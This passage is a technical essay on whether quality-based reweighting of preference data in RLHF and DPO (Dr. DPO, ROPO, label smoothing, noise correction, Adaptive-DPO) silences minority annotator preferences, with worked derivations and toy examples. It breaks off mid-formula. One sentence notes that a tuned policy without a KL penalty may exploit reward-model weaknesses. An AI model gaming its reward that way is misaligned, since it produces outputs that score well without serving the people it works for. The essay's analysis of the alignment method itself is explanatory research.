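# Whether quality-based reweighting of preference data silences minority values

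## Preference data, quality weights and what it would mean to silence a minority

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then tune it on human preferences so that it answers questions and follows instructions in ways people like. To collect these preferences, they show hired annotators a prompt with two responses and record which response each annotator prefers. Each record, called a comparison, contains the prompt, both responses and a label for the preferred one.

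Some preference data is sloppy, and developers often drop comparisons that look unreliable or give them less weight, which is called quality-based reweighting. A comparison can look unreliable because the annotator was tired or because the annotator wanted something that few others wanted. The worry is that reweighting gives both kinds the same low weight, and so removes minority values from the model along with the mistakes.

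### From one comparison to a tuned model

In one prompt from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators for each, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response is 356 words long and lists factors to consider. The other is 53 words long, and its answer is that the choice depends on personal taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give this as an example of disagreement over length. One annotator might prefer the short response.

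That label goes to a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it reads

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

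A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average of the loss $-\log\sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.13 for a label with a probability of 88% and 2.13 for a label with a probability of 12%. The formula does not include who the annotator is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one shared truth.

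Next the developer tunes the language model, called the policy and written $\pi$, to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the new distribution of responses lies from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without this term, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The best-known early example of the whole pipeline is InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, for about 33,000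 training prompts, and fitted a single reward model to all the rankings.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution, and from it one can read off the score that any policy implies: $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the gap. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this implied score into the Bradley–Terry formula:

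$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The gap $m$ is positive when the policy favours the preferred response more strongly than the starting model did.

Reweighting adds one number per comparison. If $m_i$ is the score gap on comparison $i$, from a reward model or from DPO, the weighted loss is

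$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \log\sigma(m_i).$$

Ordinary training sets every $w_i$ to 1, and filtering sets some of them to 0. A few methods instead flip labels by swapping $y_w$ and $y_l$. This goes further than a zero weight because the comparison then counts as evidence for the response the annotator rejected.

### Where the weights come from

Developers take the weights from a quality signal, some number that stands in for trustworthiness. Six are in common use.

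- Training loss. Dr. DPO, a method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives more weight to comparisons that the model already fits. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the weight as proportional to $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives the recorded label and $\beta$ is here a separate temperature setting.
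- Agreement with other annotators. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, compute the entropy of the votes on each comparison and turn low entropy into a high weight, so that a 5-to-0 vote counts for more than a 3-to-2 vote.
- Estimated annotator competence. The same method estimates how often each annotator gives the label that it infers to be true, and multiplies that person's votes by the result. An older and blunter version, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used quality-control questions to find poor workers and threw their data away.
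- Score margin. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, averaged the score gaps, and flipped the labels of the 20% with the lowest average. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removes every pair whose rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one, a test that 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets fail.
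- A judge model's rating. One of the 13 cleaning methods that Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare has GPT-4o score both responses, and removes or flips the label if the rejected response scores higher.
- Influence on a trusted validation set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each training comparison raises or lowers the loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, and *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses such estimates to filter the training data.

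Two of the signals, margin and training loss, carry the same information when one model supplies both, because a larger margin means a lower DPO loss, as *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes. A low rating also doesn't always mean that a label is suspected to be wrong. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found that pairs with small margins train a model poorly, which is a reason to drop them even if every label is sincere.

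They differ more in whose judgment determines the number: that of the majority of annotators, the developers of an outside model, or whoever wrote the validation set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* suggests using a validation set of concise responses to detect comparisons biased towards length. In the necklace example, using that set would mark the comparisons of people who sincerely wanted the long answer as faulty.

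### Why developers want them

The case for cleaning preference data relies on how often early annotators disagreed. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind Anthropic's widely used dataset, reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers on some 320 examples. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled their training data, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) estimates about 73% for its training comparisons. Choosing at random would give 50%. Later rates are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on 71.4% of judgments, with less agreement on the arts and daily life than on law and science.

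Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that human choices are noisy signs of underlying truths, and they cite both the 63% and the 72.6% as evidence of incorrect and ambiguous labels. The rates alone are not enough to show this, because mistakes and real disagreement can produce the same rate. Suppose every comparison has one right answer and each annotator independently misses it 16% of the time. Two annotators then agree about 73% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$). Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes and that 16% of annotators hold the opposite view on every comparison. Two annotators drawn at random again agree about 73% of the time.

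There is better evidence for label noise, meaning labels that do not express the annotator's considered preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and chose the same response in only 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 59% where they had first called one response only slightly better. The sample is small, but someone who reverses a choice within three days probably had no firm view to silence. The researchers on the summarization project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion produces conformity as well as correcting mistakes, so corrected mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

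Developers therefore do have something to clean, but it is less clear that they should use agreement to do it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help. Anthropic's team dropped the comparisons with the weakest stated preference and weighted the rest equally, without filtering workers by agreement. Ouyang and colleagues selected workers at hiring, partly by their agreement with the researchers' own rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75%. This is also a quality filter, although it does not appear as a weight in the loss.

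### Contested comparisons and rare contexts

In a contested comparison, groups of annotators hold opposite, considered preferences about the same prompt. MultiPref, for example, contains a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea, the other offers some ways, and the annotators split. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate this sort of disagreement from annotation error, which they confine to labels given for invalid reasons: sloppiness, misunderstood instructions, or a technical fault in the interface. Yeh and Li's formal definition has no category for contested comparisons. Each comparison comes from either a high-quality distribution with reliable labels or a low-quality one, and the task is to remove everything from the low-quality one.

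A rare context is a kind of prompt or user that seldom appears in the data and needs a different response, even if everyone agrees on what that response should be. For example, about 96% of the InstructGPT data was English, and the rest covered at least 20 other languages, including Swahili and Malayalam. Malayalam prompts are rare in this data, but people who read Malayalam may agree entirely on which reply is better.

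The distinction matters because a single score per response cannot fit both sides of a contested comparison. If 70 annotators prefer one response and 30 prefer the other, any change in the score gap that lowers the loss for one group raises it for the other, even with more data or a larger model. Malayalam prompts look different from English ones, so a large enough model can fit both if the Malayalam comparisons provide enough training signal. Weights based on agreement might not reduce that signal, but weights from a judge model that handles Malayalam poorly might.

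A rare context is hard to distinguish from a contested comparison when the prompt omits what makes the context rare. Annotators in MultiPref disagreed about how technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be. A physics student and a curious teenager need different answers, and they might agree about who needs which. But if the prompt doesn't say who is asking, the training data contains opposing labels for the same prompt, and the case behaves like a contested comparison.

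"Minority" here means a group with fewer labels in the dataset, which may not be a minority in society. Ouyang and colleagues describe their contractors as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, so a view that most of the world holds could easily be a minority view in their data. The number of labels behind a view also doesn't show how many people hold it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had at one stage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data, so a preference shared by a handful of them could have more labels behind it than one common among everybody else. Minority status also depends on the topic, since the same person can be in the minority on refusals and in the majority on length.

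### Three levels of silencing

A view can disappear from the preference data, the reward model or the tuned model, and a result about one of these does not show whether the view survives in the other two.

The relevant measure in the data is the minority's share of the total weight before and after reweighting. But minority labels may be lost before the weights are applied. The method of Huang and colleagues first replaces the individual votes with one inferred label. If that label follows the majority in a 3-to-2 vote, the two dissenting labels are lost whatever the weight. The final weight is $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where $s$ runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for consensus and $\lambda$ is a positive constant, so it never falls below one half.

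In the reward model, silencing can be measured by how well the scores predict the choices of people who hold the minority view, on comparisons kept out of training. When annotators split 70–30, a single score per response can at best give the minority's choice its true probability of 30%. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models do worse. Even after training on every annotator's label, the models produced score gaps on contested comparisons that resembled those on comparisons with high agreement.

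A tuned model silences a minority view if it never acts on it. The policy objective has the solution $\pi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. If the starting model was equally likely to give either response and the reward model has learned the 70–30 split exactly, the odds in favour of the majority's response are $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the tuned model reproduces the 70–30 split, but at $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting in DPO experiments, the odds are about 4,800 to 1. Halpern and colleagues also warn that policy optimization can magnify small gaps between scores.

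### The unweighted baseline

That last calculation used no quality weight, so ordinary training had already all but removed the minority's response. Suppose a weight now halves the influence of the minority's labels. At $\beta = 1$, the minority's response falls from 30% of replies to about 18%, which is a real loss. At $\beta = 0.1$, it falls from one reply in 4,800 to one in 4.9 million, and no user would notice. Any claim that reweighting silences a minority therefore needs a comparison with what training without the weights would have done, at the same level and with the same data and settings.

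Rafailov and colleagues show that in unweighted DPO training, each comparison's influence on the model is proportional to the probability the model gives to the opposite label. A comparison that the model gets badly wrong therefore already has more influence than one it gets right, and a quality weight strengthens or undoes that difference.

The unweighted baseline should give a weight of one to every label that an annotator supplied. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training starts. Outvoted annotators then get zero weight on that comparison, even if all the majority labels are weighted equally. In the InstructGPT data, a single contractor labelled most comparisons, so no vote took place on those and a minority label could survive as the only one. If a filter removes a fifth of the dataset, a fair test compares it with random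 removal of a fifth as well as with the full data. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy for the minority may be due only to the smaller dataset.

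## The mathematics of down-weighting comparisons that a model fits badly

Training loss is the easiest quality signal to obtain, because training already computes it, and its effect on a minority is the easiest to calculate. Suppose many annotators compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and after thinking about the choice, 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B. Assume also that the model can set the score gap for this prompt freely and that training continues until the loss stops falling. Real training usually stops sooner, and changing the gap on one prompt also shifts it on others, so the results are limits rather than forecasts. Many datasets have only one label per prompt, but the arithmetic is the same for a group of prompts that the model treats alike.

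### An 80–20 split under loss-based weights

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to A. The average loss is

$$-0.8\ln p-0.2\ln(1-p),$$

and its derivative is zero where $0.8/p=0.2/(1-p)$, which gives $p=0.8$. Unweighted training therefore reproduces the annotators' split. Each majority label then has a loss of $-\ln 0.8=0.22$ and each minority label a loss of $-\ln 0.2=1.61$.

In plain DPO, a label's pull is proportional to the probability of the opposite label, so each minority label now pulls four times as hard as each majority label. There are a quarter as many minority labels, so the two sides balance. A weight that falls as the loss rises removes some of the minority's extra pull and moves the balance towards A.

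The crudest such weighting drops every comparison whose loss exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it removes every label to which the model gives a probability below $e^{-1}$, or 37%. In the example, only the majority labels remain, so further training pushes $p$ towards 1. If the minority were 40%, the same rule would have kept every label.

A gentler rule gives each comparison a weight proportional to $e^{-\text{loss}/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the loss rises. Since $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is the model's probability for the recorded label, the weights are $p^{1/\tau}$ for the majority and $(1-p)^{1/\tau}$ for the minority. At $\tau=2$ they start at 0.89 and 0.45, so each majority label counts twice as much as each minority label. After refitting, the odds for A rise from 4 to 8, and the minority's share falls to 11%.

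The refitted model fits the minority labels worse than before, so their loss rises and their weight falls again. If $o=p/(1-p)$ stands for the odds, each round of reweighting and refitting changes them to

$$o_{\text{new}}=4\,o^{1/\tau}.$$

At $\tau=2$, the odds rise from 4 to 8, 11.3 and 13.5, and settle at 16, where $o=4\sqrt{o}$. The minority's share is then 1/17, or 5.9%. For any $\tau$ above 1, the stable odds are $4^{\tau/(\tau-1)}$. At $\tau=10$ the minority keeps 17.6%, so a mild weight reduces its share only slightly. At $\tau=1$ the odds quadruple in every round, and the minority's share shrinks toward zero.

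Small minorities lose proportionally more. At $\tau=2$ the process squares the original odds, so a 40% minority falls to 31%, while a 5% minority falls to 0.3%.

### Dr. DPO and the meaning of "robust"

Dr. DPO uses exactly these weights. With $\ell_i=-\log\sigma(m_i)$ for the DPO loss on comparison $i$, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* replaces the average loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\right).$$

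Differentiating this gives each comparison a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$, so $\beta'$ has the same role as $\tau$. The paper describes $\beta'=0.5$ as conservative and $\beta'=2$ as risk-tolerant, and recommends 1 as the default. At $\beta'=2$, the minority in the example ends with 5.9%. At $\beta'=1$, training maximises the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels. For the 80–20 comparison this average is $0.8p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.6p$, which is highest at $p=1$, so the minority ends with nothing at the default setting.

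The name suggests the opposite. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) ordinarily trains for the worst case over a set of reweighted versions of the data. If $Q$ is the reweighted version and $D$ the original data, the two goals are

$$\text{DRO: } \min_\theta\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell], \qquad \text{Dr. DPO: } \min_\theta\min_{Q}\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]+\beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,D)\big\}.$$

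DRO picks the reweighting $Q$ that makes the loss highest, within limits on how far $Q$ may stray from the original data $D$. Dr. DPO picks one that makes the loss low, with a penalty for distance from $D$. The difference is easy to miss because the Dr. DPO objective is written as a maximum over $Q$, but the quantity being maximised is the log-likelihood, which is the loss with its sign reversed. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) print the standard DRO objective and the Dr. DPO objective one after the other in *FinRegQA-EU*, which makes the mismatch visible. Methods that train for the worst case, such as the one in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), instead move weight towards comparisons with high loss.

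Dr. DPO's loss is what *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) calls a tilted loss. Its parameter $t$ increases the influence of badly fitted data when positive and reduces it when negative. Dr. DPO uses $t=-1/\beta'$. Li and colleagues recommend negative values for outliers caused by corruption, but warn that the result may be unwelcome if there is reason to think the outliers should count.

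To test Dr. DPO, its developers randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 40% of the training comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters. With 40% swapped, Dr. DPO predicted held-out labels correctly 58.8% of the time, compared with 55.2% for plain DPO. With none swapped, the figures were 66.2% and 63.6%.

These gains are real, but accuracy of this kind would not reveal the loss of a minority's preferences, because it depends only on which response has the higher score. In the 80–20 example, a model with $p=0.8$ and a model with $p=1$ both rank A first and predict 80% of the labels correctly. In some uses, no minority is at stake. Rakhmasari and colleagues, for example, trained on questions about EU financial regulation and made the rejected answers worse by planting errors, such as swapped article numbers, that nobody would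 prefer on reflection.

### ROPO

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), short for robust preference optimization, combines a filter with a new loss. It gives each comparison a weight that can vary along with the model. Each weight must lie between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to the number of comparisons the developer wants to keep. The total loss is then lowest when the best-fitted comparisons have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, so although fractional weights are allowed, the filter drops the comparisons with the highest losses. ROPO alternates between training and dropping, and Liang and colleagues recommend dropping 20%. If every comparison in a dataset had an 80–20 split, dropping 20% would remove exactly the minority labels.

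The new loss shifts the balance before the filter acts. It is a weighted sum of the DPO loss and a second term, which is the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the recorded label:

$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}}=\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\big[-\log\sigma(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

The second term never exceeds 1 before weighting, while the DPO loss has no upper limit, so a very badly fitted label adds little to the second term's pull. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 14. At $p=0.8$, a minority label then pulls 1.25 times as hard as a majority label, compared with four times in plain DPO. The balance point satisfies

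$$\frac{0.2}{1-p}-\frac{0.8}{p}=0.6\,\alpha,$$

which puts the minority's share at 2.2%, without any filtering.

Liang and colleagues prove that, with the second term alone, the best model gives A a probability of 1 if more than half the labels favour it and 0 otherwise. The term therefore tolerates noise, because random flips at any rate below one half leave the majority's choice unchanged. For the same reason, the size of the minority has no effect on the result as long as it stays below one half. Partly because of this, they keep a small amount of the DPO loss, remarking that its softer probabilities "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities". In the example, the DPO term preserves 2.2%, while the second term alone would preserve nothing.

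One experiment also suggests that the right amount of suppression depends on the task. Smaller values of $\alpha$ worked better for dialogue and larger ones for summarization. Liang and colleagues attribute this to answers being more diverse in dialogue and summarization being more objective. Contested comparisons are probably more common in dialogue, so a developer who tunes $\alpha$ on summaries and uses the same value for dialogue may suppress more dissent than the task warrants.

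### Label smoothing and noise correction

Two other responses to unreliable labels leave every comparison in the data and change what each label counts as evidence for. Both assume that some fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels, below one half, is the reverse of what it should be. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare them. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss for the recorded label and $\ell^{\leftrightarrow}$ the loss for the same comparison with the label reversed. Then

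$$\ell_{\text{smoothed}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell+\varepsilon\,\ell^{\leftrightarrow},\qquad \ell_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell^{\leftrightarrow}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Label smoothing treats each label as slightly doubtful. In the 80–20 example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the model settles at $p=0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. This form of robustness therefore favours the minority, whose share rises from 20% to 26%. It would favour any minority in the same way, because smoothing moves every split towards 50–50, including splits caused by mistakes.

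Noise correction does the reverse. It subtracts the effect that random flips would have had, and the minority's share becomes

$$\frac{0.2-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The fitted probability of the minority preference is 12.5% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and zero at $\varepsilon=0.2$. At higher $\varepsilon$ the best value of $p$ is still 1, so the minority preference gets zero probability whenever the assumed error rate is at least as large as the minority's share.

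Smoothing and correction change the gradient differently from ROPO and Dr. DPO. Smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every label's gradient weight, and correction adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to it. Correction therefore gives each minority label more weight than plain DPO does, but it adds the same amount to each majority label, and there are four times as many majority labels.

When the assumption is true, correction works very well. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues built a dataset of film reviews in which a sentiment classifier defined the right answer, then flipped 40% of the labels at random, so every dissenting label was an error by construction. They trained several models to write positive reviews. The corrected model reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and smoothing 0.83. *Inducing Robustness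 in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) extends the correction to methods that score responses segment by segment, and also treats a reversed label as noise.

### What the tuned model does with the remaining minority

Whether tuning uses DPO or a separate reward model, it raises the fitted odds to the power $1/\beta$, as in the earlier 70–30 example, and multiplies the result by the starting model's odds. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and $\beta=0.1$, the unweighted 4-to-1 odds become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. The table compares this with the same calculation for each method.

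| Method | Minority's share in the fitted preferences | Odds for A in the tuned model, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 26% | 35,000 to 1 |
| No weighting | 20% | 1 million to 1 |
| Noise correction, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 12.5% | 280 million to 1 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=2$ | 5.9% | 1.1 trillion to 1 |
| ROPO's loss without its filter, $\alpha=14$ | 2.2% | $3.5\times10^{16}$ to 1 |
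| Dr. DPO at its default, noise correction at $\varepsilon=0.2$, or dropping losses above 1 | 0% | no limit |

A user would see response A in every row. Abandoning quality weights would not change this, and neither would a moderate weight in the minority's favour. If each minority label counted three times, the tuned model would give B about 5% of the time. At four times, it would give A and B equally often, and at five times it would give B about 90% of the time. Making B the more common response therefore requires weighting minority labels more than four times as heavily, which silences most of the majority.

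Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They show that it can occur even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. With no KL penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to make the policy give the majority's response every time. Even at $\beta=1$, a starting model that favours A by 9 to 1 leads to a tuned model that favours A by 36 to 1, so the 20% minority who prefer the other response get it less than 3% of the time. Stopping training early reduces the effect, but Xiao and colleagues argue that this cannot eliminate it, because the objective itself has the wrong optimum.

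So the objection to quality weighting is weak for lopsided splits and low values of $\beta$, but stronger for close splits. With 55% for A and 45% for B, an unweighted model at $\beta=0.1$ gives B in about 12% of replies. Dr. DPO reduces this to under 2% at $\beta'=2$ and to zero at its default $\beta'$.

It is also stronger if developers fix the policy step. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied responses, so that the ideal policy reproduces the reward model's split. In their test on Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57. If the fix worked perfectly, the minority's share of replies would equal its share in the reward model. That share is 20% without weights and 5.9% with weights at $\tau=2$, so the weights would account for the whole loss.

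### A rare context that the filter deletes

In a rare context, the policy step does not make the weights harmless, because unweighted training can get the answer right. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, each between an answer with tables and an answer in plain prose. In 980 of them, the annotator prefers the tables. In the other 20, the user mentions using a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, and the annotator prefers the prose. The annotators all agree on which format is better in each context.

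Early in training, a model may have learned that people like tables without having learned that the screen reader matters. Its best constant prediction is then a 98% probability for tables on every prompt. Each of the 980 common labels has a loss of 0.02, and each of the 20 exceptions has a loss of 3.91. If the developer now drops the worst-fitted 5%, or 50 comparisons, the filter removes all 20 exceptions and 30 ordinary comparisons. Tables are the preferred answer in all 950 remaining comparisons, and none of them mentions a screen reader. Applying the filter again later does not help, because training on the remaining data does not teach the model to fit the missing comparisons better.

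Without the weights, training would have gone on to fit the 20 exceptions. The score gap in favour of tables can be written as $a+b\,s$, where $s$ is 1 if the prompt mentions a screen reader and 0 if it doesn't. Only the exceptions affect $b$, and each pushes it down with a strength of 0.98. So $b$ falls until the model prefers prose for these users, and the model can fit all 1,000 comparisons. In the 80–20 comparison, no value of $b$ can fit every label, because the opposing labels share a prompt.

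Soft weights remove the contested minority's influence but only delay learning of the rare context. At $\tau=1$ they cut the pull of the 20 exceptions to about a fiftieth of its unweighted strength, but nothing opposes that pull. As $b$ moves, the loss on the exceptions falls and their weight recovers. With only one or a few passes through the data, though, the model may never learn the rare context.

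ROPO filters midway through training, when the danger is greatest. Liang and colleagues recognize that the filter can discard important prompts, such as one written to reduce occupational discrimination, so they add a step to recover them. For each discarded comparison, the model writes new responses. The developer pairs each with one of the two original responses, labels the original as preferred, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This brings back the prompt but not the annotator's choice between the two originals. In the screen-reader example, the pair with the lowest loss would probably be one in which the original table is labelled as preferred, because the model already favours tables.

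If the data also contains mistakes, the filter removes them at the same rate as the exceptions. Suppose 49 of the 980 ordinary labels are mistakes. Before the model learns about screen readers, these and the 20 exceptions all have the same loss, so the filter picks its 50 removals from 69 labels. On average it removes 72% of each group, or about 36 mistakes and 14 or 15 exceptions. The worst-fitted comparisons were also a mixture in ROPO's own test. After Liang and colleagues randomly flipped some labels in a summarization dataset, 60% of the comparisons in the worst-fitted fifth had flipped labels, and the other 40% had the annotators' original labels.

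Trimming can use a criterion other than the loss. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against an attacker who flips up to $K$ labels by removing the $K$ comparisons where a flip could do the most damage. In their simplified model, this damage score depends on the distance between the two responses' features, not on which response won. Majority and minority labels on the same pair therefore have the same score. A cutoff that doesn't split tied scores keeps or removes them together, so the prompt keeps its 80–20 split unless it is removed entirely.

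A rare context has less protection. Yang and colleagues prove that trimming clean data changes the average gradient by at most $4\beta K/N$, which is 0.02 when $\beta=0.1$ and 50 of 1,000 comparisons are removed. In the same model, a rare context with 20 comparisons can contribute at most 0.004 to the average gradient, so the guarantee holds even if all 20 are removed.

### Why loss cannot tell dissent from error

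A better rule for turning losses into weights would not protect the contested comparison, because mistakes and real disagreement can produce the same labels. The 80–20 split could mean that 80% of annotators prefer A, 20% prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. It could also mean that everyone prefers A but each annotator independently records the wrong response 20% of the time. The data contains the prompt, the responses and the labels, but not who gave each label.

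In both populations, each label independently favours B with a probability of 20%, so both produce any given dataset with the same probability. The same training procedure therefore gives the same distribution of models, losses and weights for both. So a rule that removes 95% of the mistakes in the second population must also remove 95% of the considered dissent in the first. This is true of any rule based on loss or on another signal calculated only from these data.

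The two populations are the ends of a continuous range. If a share $s$ of annotators prefer B and a fraction $e$ of labels are random errors, the observed share of labels for B is

$$s(1-e)+(1-s)\,e=s+e-2se.$$

A 10% minority with a 12.5% error rate also produces 20%. Noise correction with $\varepsilon=0.125$ would recover the 10% exactly, so the correction does not inherently silence anyone. Its result is right if the error rate the developer assumes is the true one. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the rate is known and propose tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Held-out labels from the same annotators cannot identify the true rate, because their distribution is the same in every one of these populations.

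The argument also weakens an inference in two of the papers. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* and *ROPO* both report gains over plain DPO on data with no added noise, and both conclude that the original labels already contained noise. They probably did contain some, but a method that down-weights high-loss labels would also down-weight dissenting ones, so the gains cannot show how much of what it suppressed was error.

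There is a respectable theory behind the belief that wrong labels have higher loss. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, study classification in which every input has one true label and errors depend only on that label. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that an annotator records label $j$ when the truth is $i$. Their condition is that each diagonal entry is larger than every other entry in its row and column:

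$$T_{ii}>\max\Big\{\max_{j\neq i}T_{ij},\ \max_{j\neq i}T_{ji}\Big\}\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Among examples with the same recorded label, the correct ones then have a smaller loss than the incorrect ones under the best possible model. With two responses and equal error rates in both directions, the condition only requires that fewer than half the labels are wrong. The result also holds for an imperfect model if its probabilities are close enough to the best model's, which at a 20% error rate means within 0.3.

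A contested comparison breaks the first assumption because no single label is true for everyone, but the calculation doesn't reveal this. If a developer takes A as the truth, the 20% who chose B look like a 20% error rate, the condition on $T$ holds, and their labels count as incorrect under the theorem. Liang and colleagues make the same choice by defining a clean label as one that the true preference distribution favours with a probability above one half, so a minority label can never be clean, however considered it is.

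The screen-reader example fails at a different point. Each of its prompts has one right answer, and without errors the model's probabilities are allowed to be off by up to 0.5. But the half-trained model gives the correct label a probability of 0.02, when the best model would give it nearly 1. Training for longer before filtering can close that gap and keep the rare context in the data. Longer training doesn't help the contested comparison, where the minority's loss is still 1.61 when the model fits the data as well as any model can.

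## Experiments with simulated minorities

In an ordinary dataset, nobody can tell which of the labels a model fits poorly are mistakes and which are reasoned disagreement. Some researchers therefore create a minority themselves, by reversing labels in a real dataset or simulating the annotators, so they know which labels a method should have kept.

### Adaptive-DPO

Most methods that give unusual labels less weight are described as handling noise, but Adaptive-DPO, a method for tuning image generators, openly targets minorities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, developed it on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of 959,000 comparisons in which users of a web application chose between two images generated from the same prompt. They use "minority samples" to mean both errors by lazy or confused annotators and "valid but niche preferences" that reflect a culture, a style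 or a personal taste.

One prompt in the dataset asks for a fantasy illustration of a girl who used to be a cat. Zhang and colleagues showed the prompt's two images to 25 people. Eighteen preferred the image that the dataset records as the loser, and seven (28%) agreed with the recorded label. The label could still be a mistake, but that much support suggests some people really have this preference, and the method aims to suppress labels like it.

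To find such labels, Adaptive-DPO compares the current model with a running average of its earlier versions. For each of these $M$ models, $\ell_m$ is the DPO gap before multiplication by $\beta$. The weight $w$ then follows from a bias $c$ and a variance $s$:

$$c=1-\frac1M\sum_{m}\sigma(\rho\,\ell_m),\qquad s=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m}(\ell_m-\bar\ell)^2,\qquad u=s\,c,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+k\,u}.$$

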